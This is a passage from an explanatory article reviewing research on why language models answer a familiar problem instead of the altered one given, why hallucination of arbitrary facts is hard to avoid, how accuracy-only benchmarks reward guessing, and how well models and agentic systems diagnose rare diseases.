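Thinking made both Qwen models much worse. On the puzzles, it also made Claude worse but made no difference to Gemini. The AIME differences for Claude and Gemini are too small to mean much with so few problems. The 80 puzzles are also variations on only ten ideas, so they provide less evidence than 80 independent puzzles would.

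To see how the familiar method took over, Jang and colleagues calculated the share of paragraphs in a model's thinking that were closer to the original problem's solution than to the altered problem's. Accuracy held up until this share reached about 40 per cent and then fell sharply. When a reasoning model ended with a wrong answer, the share tended to grow as the thinking went on.

With no hint, Qwen3-32B solved 30 per cent of the altered AIME problems. When the researchers added a note that the problem contained no typing errors, it solved between 36 and 43 per cent, depending on the wording, but it still often used the familiar method. Stopping its thinking after 2,000 tokens raised the figure to 51 per cent. However, the same limit cut its accuracy on the original problems from 73 to 29 per cent, so a developer couldn't simply shorten the model's thinking on every problem.

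Both studies tested Qwen3-32B, so differences between models can't fully explain why thinking helped in one and hurt in the other. The amount of reasoning is probably part of the explanation. Russin and colleagues compared immediate answers with answers given after at most about 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Jang and colleagues told every model to reason step by step, so even the answers with thinking off could include some working. The two results are consistent if a little reasoning helps but adding much more can hurt.

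The tasks also differ in what the model can reason about. A list of comparisons supplies every step the model needs, so working through it leads away from the remembered answer. In the rabbit problem, the familiar part is a method, and the model can use its reasoning to carry out that method. The altered puzzle is also so easy that a model trained on hard problems may search for a harder interpretation. This last point is a guess, since Jang and colleagues did not establish which part of the training causes the behaviour.

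Thinking should therefore help the beekeeper if the model uses it to go through her details and list who owns what, but much less if the model starts from the standard plan for neighbours and thinks mainly about the height of the hedge. The test scores are from early 2025, so they don't measure current models, and the tests covered only mathematics and puzzles.

### Altered medical questions

In medicine, an answer to the wrong case could harm a patient. In a study published in July 2025, Shelly Soffer and colleagues tested several commercial models on slightly changed versions of well-known puzzles and ethics cases. Mount Sinai, the New York health system where some of the researchers work, describes a case based on an old puzzle. In the original, a boy is injured in an accident with his father, and the surgeon can't operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The solution is that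 the surgeon is his mother. The researchers changed the text to state that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

The other case is closer to the beekeeper's because the model is asked for advice, and the right advice depends on whether someone has agreed. In the standard version, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. In the altered version, the parents have already consented, yet many models still recommended overriding a refusal the parents had not made. Mount Sinai's account is good evidence that models make this mistake, but it gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how often they make it.

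In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of change. They replaced the correct option in 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical examination questions, with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions of those 68 questions, prompted to reason step by step.

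| | Correct on the original questions | Correct on the altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 of 68 | 42 of 68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 of 68 | 40 of 68 |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 68 | 33 of 68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length, lost 9 and 16 percentage points, while the other four lost between 26 and 38. Unlike in the rabbit test, the reasoning models lost the least here. Nothing in the question contradicted the familiar diagnosis, so they had no odd condition to explain away.

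Bedi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning, but their design can't fully rule out that the altered questions were just harder. To choose "None of the other answers", a model has to reject every other option, which is harder than recognising a correct one. Doctors might also do worse on the altered questions, but the study didn't test them. The results support the claim that examination scores exaggerate how robust these models were. They are weaker evidence on whether a model would overlook an unusual detail in a patient's history, because the study changed only the answer options and not the patient's case.

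*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions in which an unusual detail in the patient's case makes the familiar response wrong. One patient takes a blood thinner, which would normally raise the possibility of bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain. Another question concerns a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 followed the usual routine of measuring again and suggested using the forehead, with a special cuff that doesn't exist.

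Five physicians averaged 66 per cent on these questions, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52 per cent. The physicians fell for some of the same traps. On the 20 questions that most of them got wrong, they averaged 36 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51 per cent. There are no unaltered versions of the questions to compare against, so we can't tell how much of the models' shortfall came from giving the familiar response and how much from other weaknesses. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases in practice.

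All three medical studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates they report are probably higher than those of the best current models. The riddles are a better guide to models from early 2026, although they involve no medicine and no thinking.

### When the familiar answer is reasonable

People make mistakes when they write, and a good reader often corrects them without comment. Suppose someone asks how to bake a loaf with 100 grams of salt. For every person who wants such a loaf, there may be 10,000 who want one with 10 grams. If 1 in 500 of those people types an extra zero, there will be 20 typos for each genuine request. A model that assumes 10 grams is then right 20 times out of 21.

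The same reasoning gives a different answer for the beekeeper. An extra zero or a missing "not" is an easy slip, but hardly anyone would write by accident that she had inherited half a cottage and that the child's parent owned the other half. A detail that takes a whole clause to state is much less likely to be a mistake than a single wrong digit, and even less likely if the rest of the question depends on it. Jang and colleagues accept that a model isn't inherently wrong to suspect an error by the user. But that suspicion is hard to justify after the user has said there are no errors, or when the supposed error is a full sentence saying that the question is not a particular puzzle.

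The harm a wrong guess could do matters as well as its probability. A wrong guess about the name of a cowboy's horse does little harm, but a model that assumes the parents in the transfusion case have refused, when they have agreed, may set a doctor against a family for no reason. Even when a detail is fairly likely to be a typing error, it is worth checking with the user if the answer could do harm.

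A model can also state its assumption. It can answer the question as written and add that 100 grams looks like a slip for 10, or answer for 10 grams and mention that the question said 100. If the model began its reply by stating its assumption that the other family lived next door, the beekeeper could correct it. Without that statement, she may not notice that the sensible advice about hedges was meant for someone with a neighbour.

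## Why a wrong answer can sound as sure as a right one

If a model tells the beekeeper that her licence lets her unload hives beside the lock, the sentence reads the same whether it is true or invented. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking three assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

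A wrong answer can sound sure partly because of how the program turns probabilities into text. A model with no information about a birthday might spread its probability almost evenly over 365 dates, which would accurately reflect that lack of information. But the program then picks one date and prints it, so the user sees "7 March" without seeing that its probability was only about 1 in 365.

### A minimum error rate for arbitrary facts

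Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a base model, which has been through pretraining but not post-training, must get some arbitrary facts wrong if it is calibrated. Calibration usually means that stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to the information in generated text. Roughly, the pieces of information that a calibrated model generates with a given probability must, on average, have the same probability in the text it learned from. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because an uncalibrated model could predict text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

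Their result is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

The share of facts that appear only once in the training data estimates the missing mass, which is the chance that the next fact will be new. A calibrated model has to assign about that much total probability to statements outside its training data. It has no way to separate the true statements from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

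A model could avoid errors by always replying "I don't know", or by only repeating sentences from its training data. But such a model would predict text poorly, and pretraining rewards predicting text well.

The 2025 paper extends the result to models that respond to prompts and can decline to answer. Its proof turns the model into a judge of whether statements are true. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true ones drawn from the training source and half are false ones drawn at random. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. If |V| is the number of valid ones, then

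error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. The judge can go wrong in two ways. If it accepts a false statement, the model must give that statement a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the statement's weight in the test, so the model generates it at least twice as often as the test penalises it. If the judge rejects a true statement, the model must give that statement a low probability. Calibration requires the low-probability statements together to get about as much probability from the model as they have in real text. Only a few of them are valid, and each of those gets very little, so most of the total goes to false ones.

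For example, suppose the training data states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20 per cent of new questions from the same source will be about someone whose birthday the model has never seen. A guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, so a base model that answers them all will get nearly 20 per cent of its answers wrong. For N training examples, the exact bound, which holds with at least 99 per cent probability, is

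error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If N is 100 million and calibration is perfect, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 20 − 0.5 − 1.5, or about 18 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated method exists whose error rate is at most about 20.1 per cent here, so the bound is close to the best possible. With only a million birthday statements, the correction for sample size grows to about 12 percentage points, and the minimum falls to about 8 per cent.

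Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem. Obituaries and biographies mostly give dates, so a model that imitates them closely will give dates even for people it has never read about.

The theorem makes strong assumptions: the training text contains no errors, its examples are independent of one another, the questions come from the same source as the training text, each fact can be written in only one way, and knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. Most of these make the model's task easier than it is, so relaxing them should raise the error rate. Kalai and colleagues also report that later experiments by other researchers largely confirm the predicted link between single mentions, calibration and hallucination.

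Post-training, however, can break the assumption of calibration. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam and found that it was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a result Kalai and Vempala reprint. So the bound doesn't apply to a finished assistant, which can learn to decline to answer. As an extreme case, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions from a fixed list, does calculations, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else, so it never hallucinates.

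The bound is only a minimum. It is zero for facts that training repeats, such as country capitals, which models rarely get wrong. But models are notorious for inventing scholarly references, even though these usually appear in several places, such as journals, indexes and authors' web pages. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since a model's weights must store much more than titles. A model may also have encoded a reference without being able to recall it.

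The terms of a small canal's licence are more like a person's birthday than a country's capital, because they may appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala mention the notes of public meetings as text full of unremarkable facts that appear nowhere else. They also point out that developers remove duplicates from training data, so a fact that appeared in several copies of a page can end up appearing only once.

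### Facts that follow from a pattern

The bound covers only arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala contrast these with systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can get right by learning how numbers work. They find "no statistical reason" for a model to hallucinate on systematic facts. Much of the beekeeper's answer is systematic, or close to it. General knowledge is enough to work out that a hedge makes bees fly higher, or that a co-owner has a say in how a shared garden is used, even if no page applies it to her cottage. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that an answer is likely to be wrong just because a model composed it.

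Models still make mistakes about systematic facts, for other reasons. A program that predicts each word from only the previous two can't correctly complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because the choice between "her" and "his" depends on the first word, which is too far back for it to use. It will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. A better model fixes this kind of error. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

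A more recent result seems to count against composed answers. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use Kalai and Vempala's framework to study what makes hallucination unavoidable. They define innovation as giving any probability to statements outside the training data. A model that hallucinates must be innovating, because every training statement is assumed to be true. They prove that a model that innovates also almost always hallucinates, so giving up calibration doesn't help avoid hallucination unless the model also stops saying anything new.

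To prove this, suppose at most K statements are true and the training data leaves |U| statements unseen, each as likely to be true as any other. Each unseen statement then has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. With 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, that limit is 1 in 1,000. Das and Srivastava also show that, with at least 95 per cent probability, at least 98 per cent of this model's new output would be false. More training data doesn't change the result as long as the model keeps producing new statements. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound weakened as the training data grew, which left open the possibility that enough text would solve the problem.

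However, the proof assumes that nothing distinguishes a true unseen statement from a false one. That is reasonable for birthdays, but not for sums or most advice about hives. The framework also ignores what statements mean and counts a statement as true only if it belongs to the source of the training data. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it said something correct that Wikipedia leaves out, and OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture would be a hallucination too.

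Das and Srivastava tested the link with small programs that predict each word from the one to six words before it, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. People and language models judged whether each new piece of text could pass as a review. The share that failed closely followed the share that was new. But programs this simple often write nonsense, and Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the link holds for modern models. They also suggest that feedback on a model's output may reduce hallucination while still letting the model produce new text.

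### Why later training leaves guessing in place

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, and it has reduced hallucination considerably. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers measure progress has kept it from reducing hallucination further. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing scores higher on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model with a 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday, for example, averages 1/365 of a point by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know".

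"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten tests used in prominent model rankings. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so the scores can encourage guessing even if models are never trained on the tests themselves.

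A score can leave out a lot, as a comparison by Kalai and colleagues shows. They gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA, first without saying how they would score the answers and then with an instruction to make a best guess.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
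| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first test, o4-mini looks better than GPT-5-mini if only right answers count, but it gave almost four times as many wrong ones. When both were told to guess, GPT-5-mini did slightly better. It answered an additional 62 per cent or so of the questions, but its share of right answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points. Roughly one in eleven of the answers it had withheld would have been right, so withholding them was reasonable.

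This shows that accuracy scores reward guessing, but finding out how much of the guessing in current models results from those scores would require comparing models trained towards different ones. GPT-5-mini is evidence that a developer can release a model that often declines to answer and accept a lower score. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a search sometimes finds nothing useful, and a guess still scores better than admitting the model doesn't know.

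Kalai and colleagues propose that tests penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, a penalty of

t/(1 − t)

makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. To see why, let p be that chance. The expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is zero when p equals t and positive when p is higher. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points.

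| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 |

A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. Inventing the meaning of an acronym matters much less than overstating how many people a lift can carry. National exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long used such penalties, and candidates know the rule before they decide whether to guess.

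Current models adjust too little when told the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose. But with a penalty of 3 or 9, all four were still so overconfident that they scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question. Scoring with a stated penalty is still useful for measuring this overconfidence, and developers could use it as a training target, but users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

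### How a model recognises a name

To decline at the right moments, a model needs some internal signal that it lacks the answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they left out the rest.

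They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, and the best worked for all four subjects. One pair distinguished "Michael Jordan" from the misspelled "Michael Joordan", and the film *12 Angry Men* from a non-existent "20 Angry Men".

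Adjusting these features changed what the model did, which shows that they help cause the behaviour. When the researchers strengthened the feature for unknown names, the smaller model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and it also declined to answer about a famous basketball player. It normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when they strengthened the feature for known names. Removing the direction for unknown names from the model's weights made it decline much less often. However, the researchers made large adjustments, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

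The researchers also traced part of the mechanism. Some attention heads retrieve facts about a name from its position in the text, and the feature for unknown names reduces these heads' attention to that position. The researchers found the features with a tool trained on the base model, yet the features also controlled when the assistant version declined to answer. So pretraining seems to produce a signal for whether a name is familiar, and post-training then teaches the model to use it.

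A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer, however. In this study, a model that knew a player's team and birthplace could count as knowing the player even if it didn't know his birthday. Nearly every term in the beekeeper's question is familiar, including the name of the canal company if she gives it. A model that has read about the canal's history and route may therefore have no strong signal that it has never read the company's rules on hives. It would detect a misspelled basketball player's name more easily than a gap in its knowledge of the clauses in a well-known canal's licence.

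This is an inference, because Ferrando and colleagues tested single names rather than new combinations of familiar ones. They caution that the self-knowledge they found may be specific to recalling facts. They also found features that appeared to represent uncertainty and predicted wrong answers, so models may have finer signals than whether a name is familiar.

It is even less clear how a model would detect that it has answered a more familiar case than the one described. Its training data strongly supports the usual advice for neighbours, so the model may be highly confident in that advice even though the beekeeper's case is different.

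### Knowing more and admitting ignorance

AA-Omniscience measures separately how much a model knows and how often it guesses. It gives models no tools and tells them to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the right figure is 24.8, an answer of 25 is partly correct and 28 is incorrect. Jackson and colleagues calculate three figures from these grades:

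accuracy = correct / all questions

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (partly correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not the share of all its answers that are false. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led both other measures on Artificial Analysis' current version of the test, with an accuracy of 79 per cent and a net score of 67. The 12-point difference implies that it got about 12 per cent of the questions wrong. It failed to answer 21 per cent of them correctly, so its hallucination rate was about 12/21, or 57 per cent. But of the answers that were either right or wrong, only about 13 per cent were wrong.

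The next table shows the same calculation for some earlier models. The GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku figures come from Jackson and colleagues' paper, and the GPT-5.5 figures come from results Artificial Analysis published in April 2026. The last column leaves out partly correct answers.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate | Net score | Incorrect share of right or wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
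| GPT-5 (November 2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (November 2025) | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | 13% |

GPT-5 answered far more questions correctly than Claude 4.5 Haiku but guessed so often that its net score was lower. Haiku's low hallucination rate didn't make its individual answers more trustworthy. When either model gave an answer, it was wrong more often than right. The last column is the relevant one for a user who already has an answer, and it depends on both how many questions a model can answer correctly and how often it declines to answer the rest.

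Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth. The best model scored 4.8. Fable 5.2's score of 67 is a very large improvement, especially since in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

Other models have the lowest hallucination rates. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have rates of about 4 per cent, and LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards if its name gives its size, is third at 8 per cent. Versions of Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores, from 64 to 67. The Gemini models scored lower, so each must have answered no more than about 66 per cent of the questions correctly. Each would also have got fewer than 5 per cent wrong, compared with Fable's 12 per cent.

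These results are possible because a model can answer correctly if it has encoded a fact and can recall it, but declining when it lacks the fact requires a signal that what it has recalled is unreliable, and training that makes it act on that signal. A bigger model or more text can improve recall without making the model better at declining. Learning more may even make the remaining gaps harder to detect, if the model now has some related information about almost everything, but the test doesn't measure this.

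Which model does better also depends on how serious an error is. The net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50 per cent. Suppose a model answers half of the questions correctly, gets 2 per cent wrong and declines the rest. Its net score is 48, well below Fable's 67. If each wrong answer lost three points instead, this model would score 50 − 6 = 44 and Fable would score 79 − 36 = 43, assuming that neither changed its behaviour. Someone who can easily check an answer may prefer Fable because it knows more, but the model that guesses less may suit someone who is about to act on the answer.

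Declining also means losing some right answers. In their February 2026 tests, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. Their scores imply the following changes.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

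GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers per 100 questions and 30 fewer wrong ones, which is a good trade for almost any purpose. Gemini 3 Pro gave 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones, which is still worthwhile if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but not if wrong answers are nearly harmless.

These tests use short questions with a single answer, so a model either answers or declines. A model that declined every question about a combination it hadn't read about would be useless to the beekeeper, even though it could work out much of what she needs. It would help her more by advising her on the hedge, the allergy and the co-owner's consent, and saying that it doesn't know whether her licence allows hives on the towpath.

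## Rare diseases as a test with known answers

Diagnosing rare diseases tests how well a model combines details, which short factual questions don't. The answers can also be checked, unlike much advice about unusual situations, because doctors have already established the diagnosis in each test case, often with a genetic test. A rare disease is usually defined as one that affects fewer than 1 person in 2,000. Researchers have described more than 7,000 of them, and Orphanet, a European database, records roughly how common many of them are. Many of the symptoms are common individually. For example, obesity, failing eyesight, kidney trouble and learning difficulties each have many causes, but together, in a child born with extra fingers, they suggest Bardet–Biedl syndrome.

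Doctors write up rare diseases because they are rare, so a disease with a few dozen known patients may still have journal articles and a database entry, unlike the beekeeper's combination of circumstances, which doesn't even have a name. In a diagnostic test, the right answer is therefore usually somewhere in the training data, and the model has to reach it from a description of one patient.

### Rarer diseases and lower scores

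Nguyen, Yang and colleagues pooled 15 studies with 39,529 cases in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (2026). On average, the systems put the right disease first in their lists in 43.3 per cent of cases. But the results varied far more than chance would explain, so this average is a poor guide to how a system would do on new patients.

Much of the variation came from the choice of test cases. Systems averaged 52.0 per cent on RareBench, where 29.3 per cent of the diseases are ultra-rare (affecting fewer than 1 person in a million), and 21.7 per cent on the Phenopacket Store, where 52.8 per cent are. This comparison exaggerates the effect of rarity, because two of the six RareBench results came from systems with extra help, while both Phenopacket Store results came from models working alone. The next table covers only models working alone.

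| Test set | Ultra-rare diseases | Cases per disease | Right disease first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Rare Disease List | 1.7% | 2.3 | 64.5% |
| RareBench | 29.3% | 3.7 | 14.6–46.0% |
| MAC Medline | 30.1% | 1.0 | 16.2–19.7% |
| LIRICAL (part of RareBench) | about 45% | 1.5 | 25.7–38.1% |
| Phenopacket Store | 52.8% | 7.2–8.5 | 15.4–23.6% |

Scores tended to fall by 5.8 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of ultra-rare diseases. But MAC Medline and RareBench have almost the same share of ultra-rare diseases, and the best score on one is less than half the best score on the other. MAC Medline consists of case reports from after 2022, nearly all about different diseases. How typical the patients are and how fully they are described may matter as much as rarity.

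Leaked answers could also explain some of the gap. Many test cases come from published reports, and a model that read the report in training could recall the diagnosis without working it out. Nguyen and colleagues saw a risk of this in 18 of the 19 results they pooled. The exception was the result from MAC Medline, where models working alone did badly. This suggests that leaks may have raised the other scores, but a single test set is weak evidence.

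The pooled studies also mostly tested older models, and 11 of the 19 results came from GPT-4 or GPT-4o. No study prospectively followed new patients whose diagnosis was still unknown.

### What extra training carries over

Systems with help averaged 52.5 per cent, compared with 35.4 per cent for models alone. The help was retrieval, agents (programs in which a model plans several steps and uses tools) or fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). Four of the papers tested a system with and without help on the same cases, and the gains ranged from 4.5 to 36 points.

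Fine-tuning can help a model diagnose the diseases in its training examples but do little for others. MINT, a fine-tuned model with 3 billion weights, put the right disease first in 47.6 per cent of cases when the disease was in its training set but in only 7.0 per cent when it wasn't. A system with retrieval put the right disease first in 13.8 per cent of cases involving those unseen diseases. MINT had apparently learned which symptoms go with each training disease, but not much about diagnosis in general. Retrieval did almost twice as well because it could supply information about diseases missing from the examples, although 13.8 per cent is still poor.

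A larger model may apply more of what it learns in extra training to diseases that the training left out. *RareDxR1* (2026) describes a model with 14 billion weights that listed the right disease among its first ten suggestions in 50.0 per cent of cases involving such diseases. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, did so in 28.9 per cent. This doesn't contradict the MINT result, because listing the right disease in the first ten is much easier than ranking it first. In both studies, "unseen" means only that a disease was absent from the extra training, and the models may well have read about it in pretraining.

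Developers can also write examples for diseases that lack them. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, trained a model called RaDaR on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 synthetic ones. Other models had written the synthetic cases from databases of symptoms. In an experiment with a smaller model, the synthetic cases raised accuracy by 7.3 points for diseases with no published case in the training set. A model trained only on synthetic cases did about as well as one trained only on published ones (39.1 against 37.6 per cent). The method depends on the databases for its facts, so the researchers couldn't write cases for nearly 2,000 rare diseases that had no usable list of symptoms.

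### Software that looks up every disease

Exomiser, a conventional program that many diagnostic laboratories use, compares a coded list of the patient's symptoms with profiles that experts have compiled for thousands of diseases. It can therefore find a disease even if few web pages mention it. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) tested Exomiser and seven language models on 5,213 published cases. Exomiser ranked the right disease first in 35.5 per cent of cases and among the first ten in 58.5 per cent. The best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, ranked it first in 23.6 per cent and among the first ten in 36.8 per cent.

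The test suited Exomiser in one respect, because every system received the symptoms as standard terms, the form Exomiser needs. Such terms leave out much of what a doctor would write. When Chen and colleagues used them to replace the full records from one Beijing hospital, RaDaR listed the right disease among its first five in 35.1 per cent of cases, down from 66.9 per cent. Several of Reese's co-authors also helped develop Exomiser, although the scoring was automatic and followed the same rules for every system.

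Chen and colleagues report that RaDaR beat the conventional tools on the same 5,213 cases, listing the right disease among its first five suggestions in 48.2 per cent of them. In Reese and colleagues' results, Exomiser listed the right disease among its first three suggestions in 46.3 per cent of cases, so RaDaR's lead over Exomiser for the first five is at most about two points and may not exist.

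### What models know about the diseases

A model may misdiagnose a patient because it doesn't know the disease, or because it knows the disease but doesn't recognise it in the patient. Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) tested the knowledge directly in *A systematic assessment of large language models’ knowledge of rare diseases*. They asked six models for the main symptoms and causal genes of all 10,892 conditions in Orphanet, and compared the answers with lists compiled by experts.

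The symptom lists matched poorly, with a median score below 0.10 for every model. The score is the number of symptoms on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of 15 with two symptoms in common would score 0.07. The results for genes were better, with Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o typically naming over 60 per cent of the right ones. Each gene has one standard symbol, while people describe the same symptom in many ways.

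Groza and colleagues then put the models' symptom lists into LIRICAL, a conventional program that ranks diseases by how well they fit a patient. LIRICAL did as well with Claude's lists as with Orphanet's. But when the researchers gave the models the patients' symptoms and asked for a diagnosis, the share of cases with the right disease among the first ten answers rarely exceeded 10 per cent. The models were apparently better at listing a disease's symptoms than at identifying the disease from them, which fits the earlier finding that facts are harder to recall in reverse.

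Strict scoring probably made this gap look larger than it is. In *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 4,917 cases from the same collection and accepted the general name of a disease when the patient had one genetic subtype of it. GPT-4o listed the right disease among its first ten suggestions in 31 per cent of cases. It did about as well in nine other languages as in English. Each of those languages accounts for only 1 to 5 per cent of web pages, so a model can evidently use medical knowledge in a language other than the one in which it learned most of it.

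Groza and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between how common a disease is and how well the models described it. This makes it less likely that scores fall on ultra-rare diseases just because few people have them. They also conclude that models don't simply mirror how often the web mentions something, but their result doesn't establish this. They counted patients rather than documents, and a disease with few patients can still be well documented.

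### Adding sources and a procedure

More recent systems let a model look things up as it works. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, which is built around an existing language model. DeepRare searches for papers, guidelines and similar patients, proposes diagnoses, looks for evidence for and against each, and starts again if the evidence supports none of them. It put the right disease first in 57.2 per cent of cases on average, compared with 33.4 per cent for the best model working alone. On 163 cases from a Shanghai hospital, DeepRare scored 64.4 per cent and five experienced physicians averaged 54.6 per cent. The physicians could use search engines but saw only a list of symptom terms, which is not how doctors normally work.

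Three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which DeepRare's first five suggestions were all wrong. Only 2.5 per cent of the failures came from a factual error in its reasoning. In 41 per cent, it gave too much weight to a vague finding or too little to an informative one. In another 38.5 per cent, it chose a disease that looks similar, such as Cornelia de Lange syndrome for a patient with the less familiar CTCF-related disorder. Some of these errors look as if DeepRare answered a more familiar case than the one it was given, but the symptom terms didn't always contain enough information to tell the similar diseases apart.

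*Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026), from the Vanderbilt group behind the meta-analysis, measures how much each kind of help contributes to diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians wrote down a diagnostic procedure, which they revised after watching a model apply it to 50 cases. The model starts from the patient's most specific features, builds a case for and against each candidate disease, searches again if a feature remains unexplained, and compares the leading candidate with rarer diseases that might fit better. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 ranked the right disease first as the researchers added each kind of help.

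| What GPT-5.4 had | LIRICAL | Phenopacket Store, diseases not linked to Orphanet | Phenopacket Store, additional cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's features | 34.3% | 6.0% | 10.1% |
| and a better prompt | 36.8% | 4.7% | 10.1% |
| and access to medical sources | 44.9% | 30.7% | 48.7% |
| and the full procedure with its tools | 55.9% | 60.7% | 56.4% |

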